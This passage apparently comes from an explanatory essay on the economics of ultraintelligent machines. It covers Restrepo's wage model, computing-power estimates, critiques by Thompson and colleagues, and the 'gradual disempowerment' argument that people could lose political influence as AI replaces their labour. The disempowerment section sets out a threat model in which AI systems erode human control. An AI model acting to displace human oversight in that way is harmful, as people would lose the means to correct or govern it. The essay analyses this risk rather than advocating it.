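Restrepo concludes that computers will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. In the example with ten people, where inspection was a bottleneck, the people and 1,000 machines together could have produced only 100 usable designs a day, instead of 50,050, if the people had done all the inspecting. So comparative advantage doesn't keep a bottleneck job exclusively human once there are enough machines.

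Wages then settle at no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace the workers. Suppose replacing a worker takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50 of goods a day. That worker can then earn up to $50 a day. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses. But they stop rising with the size of the economy, so labour's share of total income approaches zero as computing power grows.

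Whether machines make humans obsolete depends heavily on how much computing power is available. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computing as the brain does, those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. His figure for computers is from 2023, and the total must be higher by now. Some jobs also need far less computing than a whole brain does. Still, knowing how to build an ultraintelligent machine would not by itself make billions of workers redundant. He also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, in which case eight billion brains would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

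Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work will never be automated, because it isn't important enough. In his paper, he calls this only an "intriguing possibility", and if all work turned out to be a bottleneck, computers would do some of every kind. Pay for supplementary work would also be limited, because employers would use computers instead if it rose high enough. People in such jobs would earn wages, but growth would not depend on them. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas with AGI "we would not be missed".

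He still argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Some workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

The argument is weaker if workers also need scarce resources such as land and energy, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But people who had only their labour to sell might not benefit from that rise.

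Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's *Discussion* (2025) raises two further objections to the claim that workers would benefit. First, Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers might lose by going from partial to full automation. They cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when automation mainly took over workers' most expert tasks. Second, Restrepo's model assumes that workers receive the value of what they produce, which might not happen if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics.

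Some points made by Thompson and colleagues suggest that people might remain useful for longer. Sport depends on human struggle and achievement, so a machine might be unable to replace an athlete however well it played. They also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the study covers ordinary automation, and a machine that found much cheaper methods could shorten the delay.

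People who become economically redundant need not be poor, since they could live on income from computers as some people now live on rent. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing. In the essay that follows Good's in the 1962 book, Oliver Selfridge had already suggested paying the unemployed so much that people would willingly give up half their pay to have a job.

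### Losing influence

If the economy doesn't need people's work, people might also lose political influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. People now influence large institutions deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and also because the institutions depend on them. For example, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reason to keep them fairly content. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken.

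*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue. Such a state has less reason to look after its citizens than one that taxes their wages, and a state that taxed mainly AI would be in a similar position. The paper says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which seems doubtful for the last two. A state that paid its citizens generously but ignored their wishes would be an equally good example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

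People could start to lose influence while still working. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Employers might prefer such teams if they were more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well. Much important work could then move away from what people value, even though people took part in all of it.

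Critics doubt that people would lose influence so easily. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to workers who lose their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues expect voting itself to lose power, so having elections doesn't settle the matter. Voters could stay in control without working if governments respect elections mainly because of law and habit, but elections might continue with much less effect if governments respect them mainly because they need voters' labour and taxes.

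*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave too much of the social process unexplained. This gap is serious because people can depend on something without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Surviving humans would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. An argument that AI would take over most work gives a reason why people's influence might decline, but it doesn't establish either loss.

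People could lose influence regardless of who designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and even before such a machine existed. They might lose it to many ordinary AI systems, each worse than the best humans at something important.

### The four conclusions and the machine's origin

The table applies to a machine that is already ultraintelligent. The machine's origin mainly affects whether the gap will keep growing and which invention was the last that people needed to make.

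| Conclusion | Humans designed the machine | Another machine designed it | Nobody designed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It far surpasses every human | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |
| The gap keeps growing | The machine can take the first step if it is a better designer than the whole team that made it; further steps need continued gains | The same, with the earlier machine in place of the team | Needs another reason to think the machine can improve on itself, and then continued gains |
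| People need make no more inventions | If the machine is docile and can invent enough; the machine itself may be the last necessary invention | On the same conditions; the last necessary invention came before this machine | On the same conditions; the last necessary invention may be hard to identify |
| The economy no longer needs human work | If machines are cheap and plentiful, and few buyers insist on human work | On the same conditions | On the same conditions, which may be harder to meet if nobody knows how to copy the machine |
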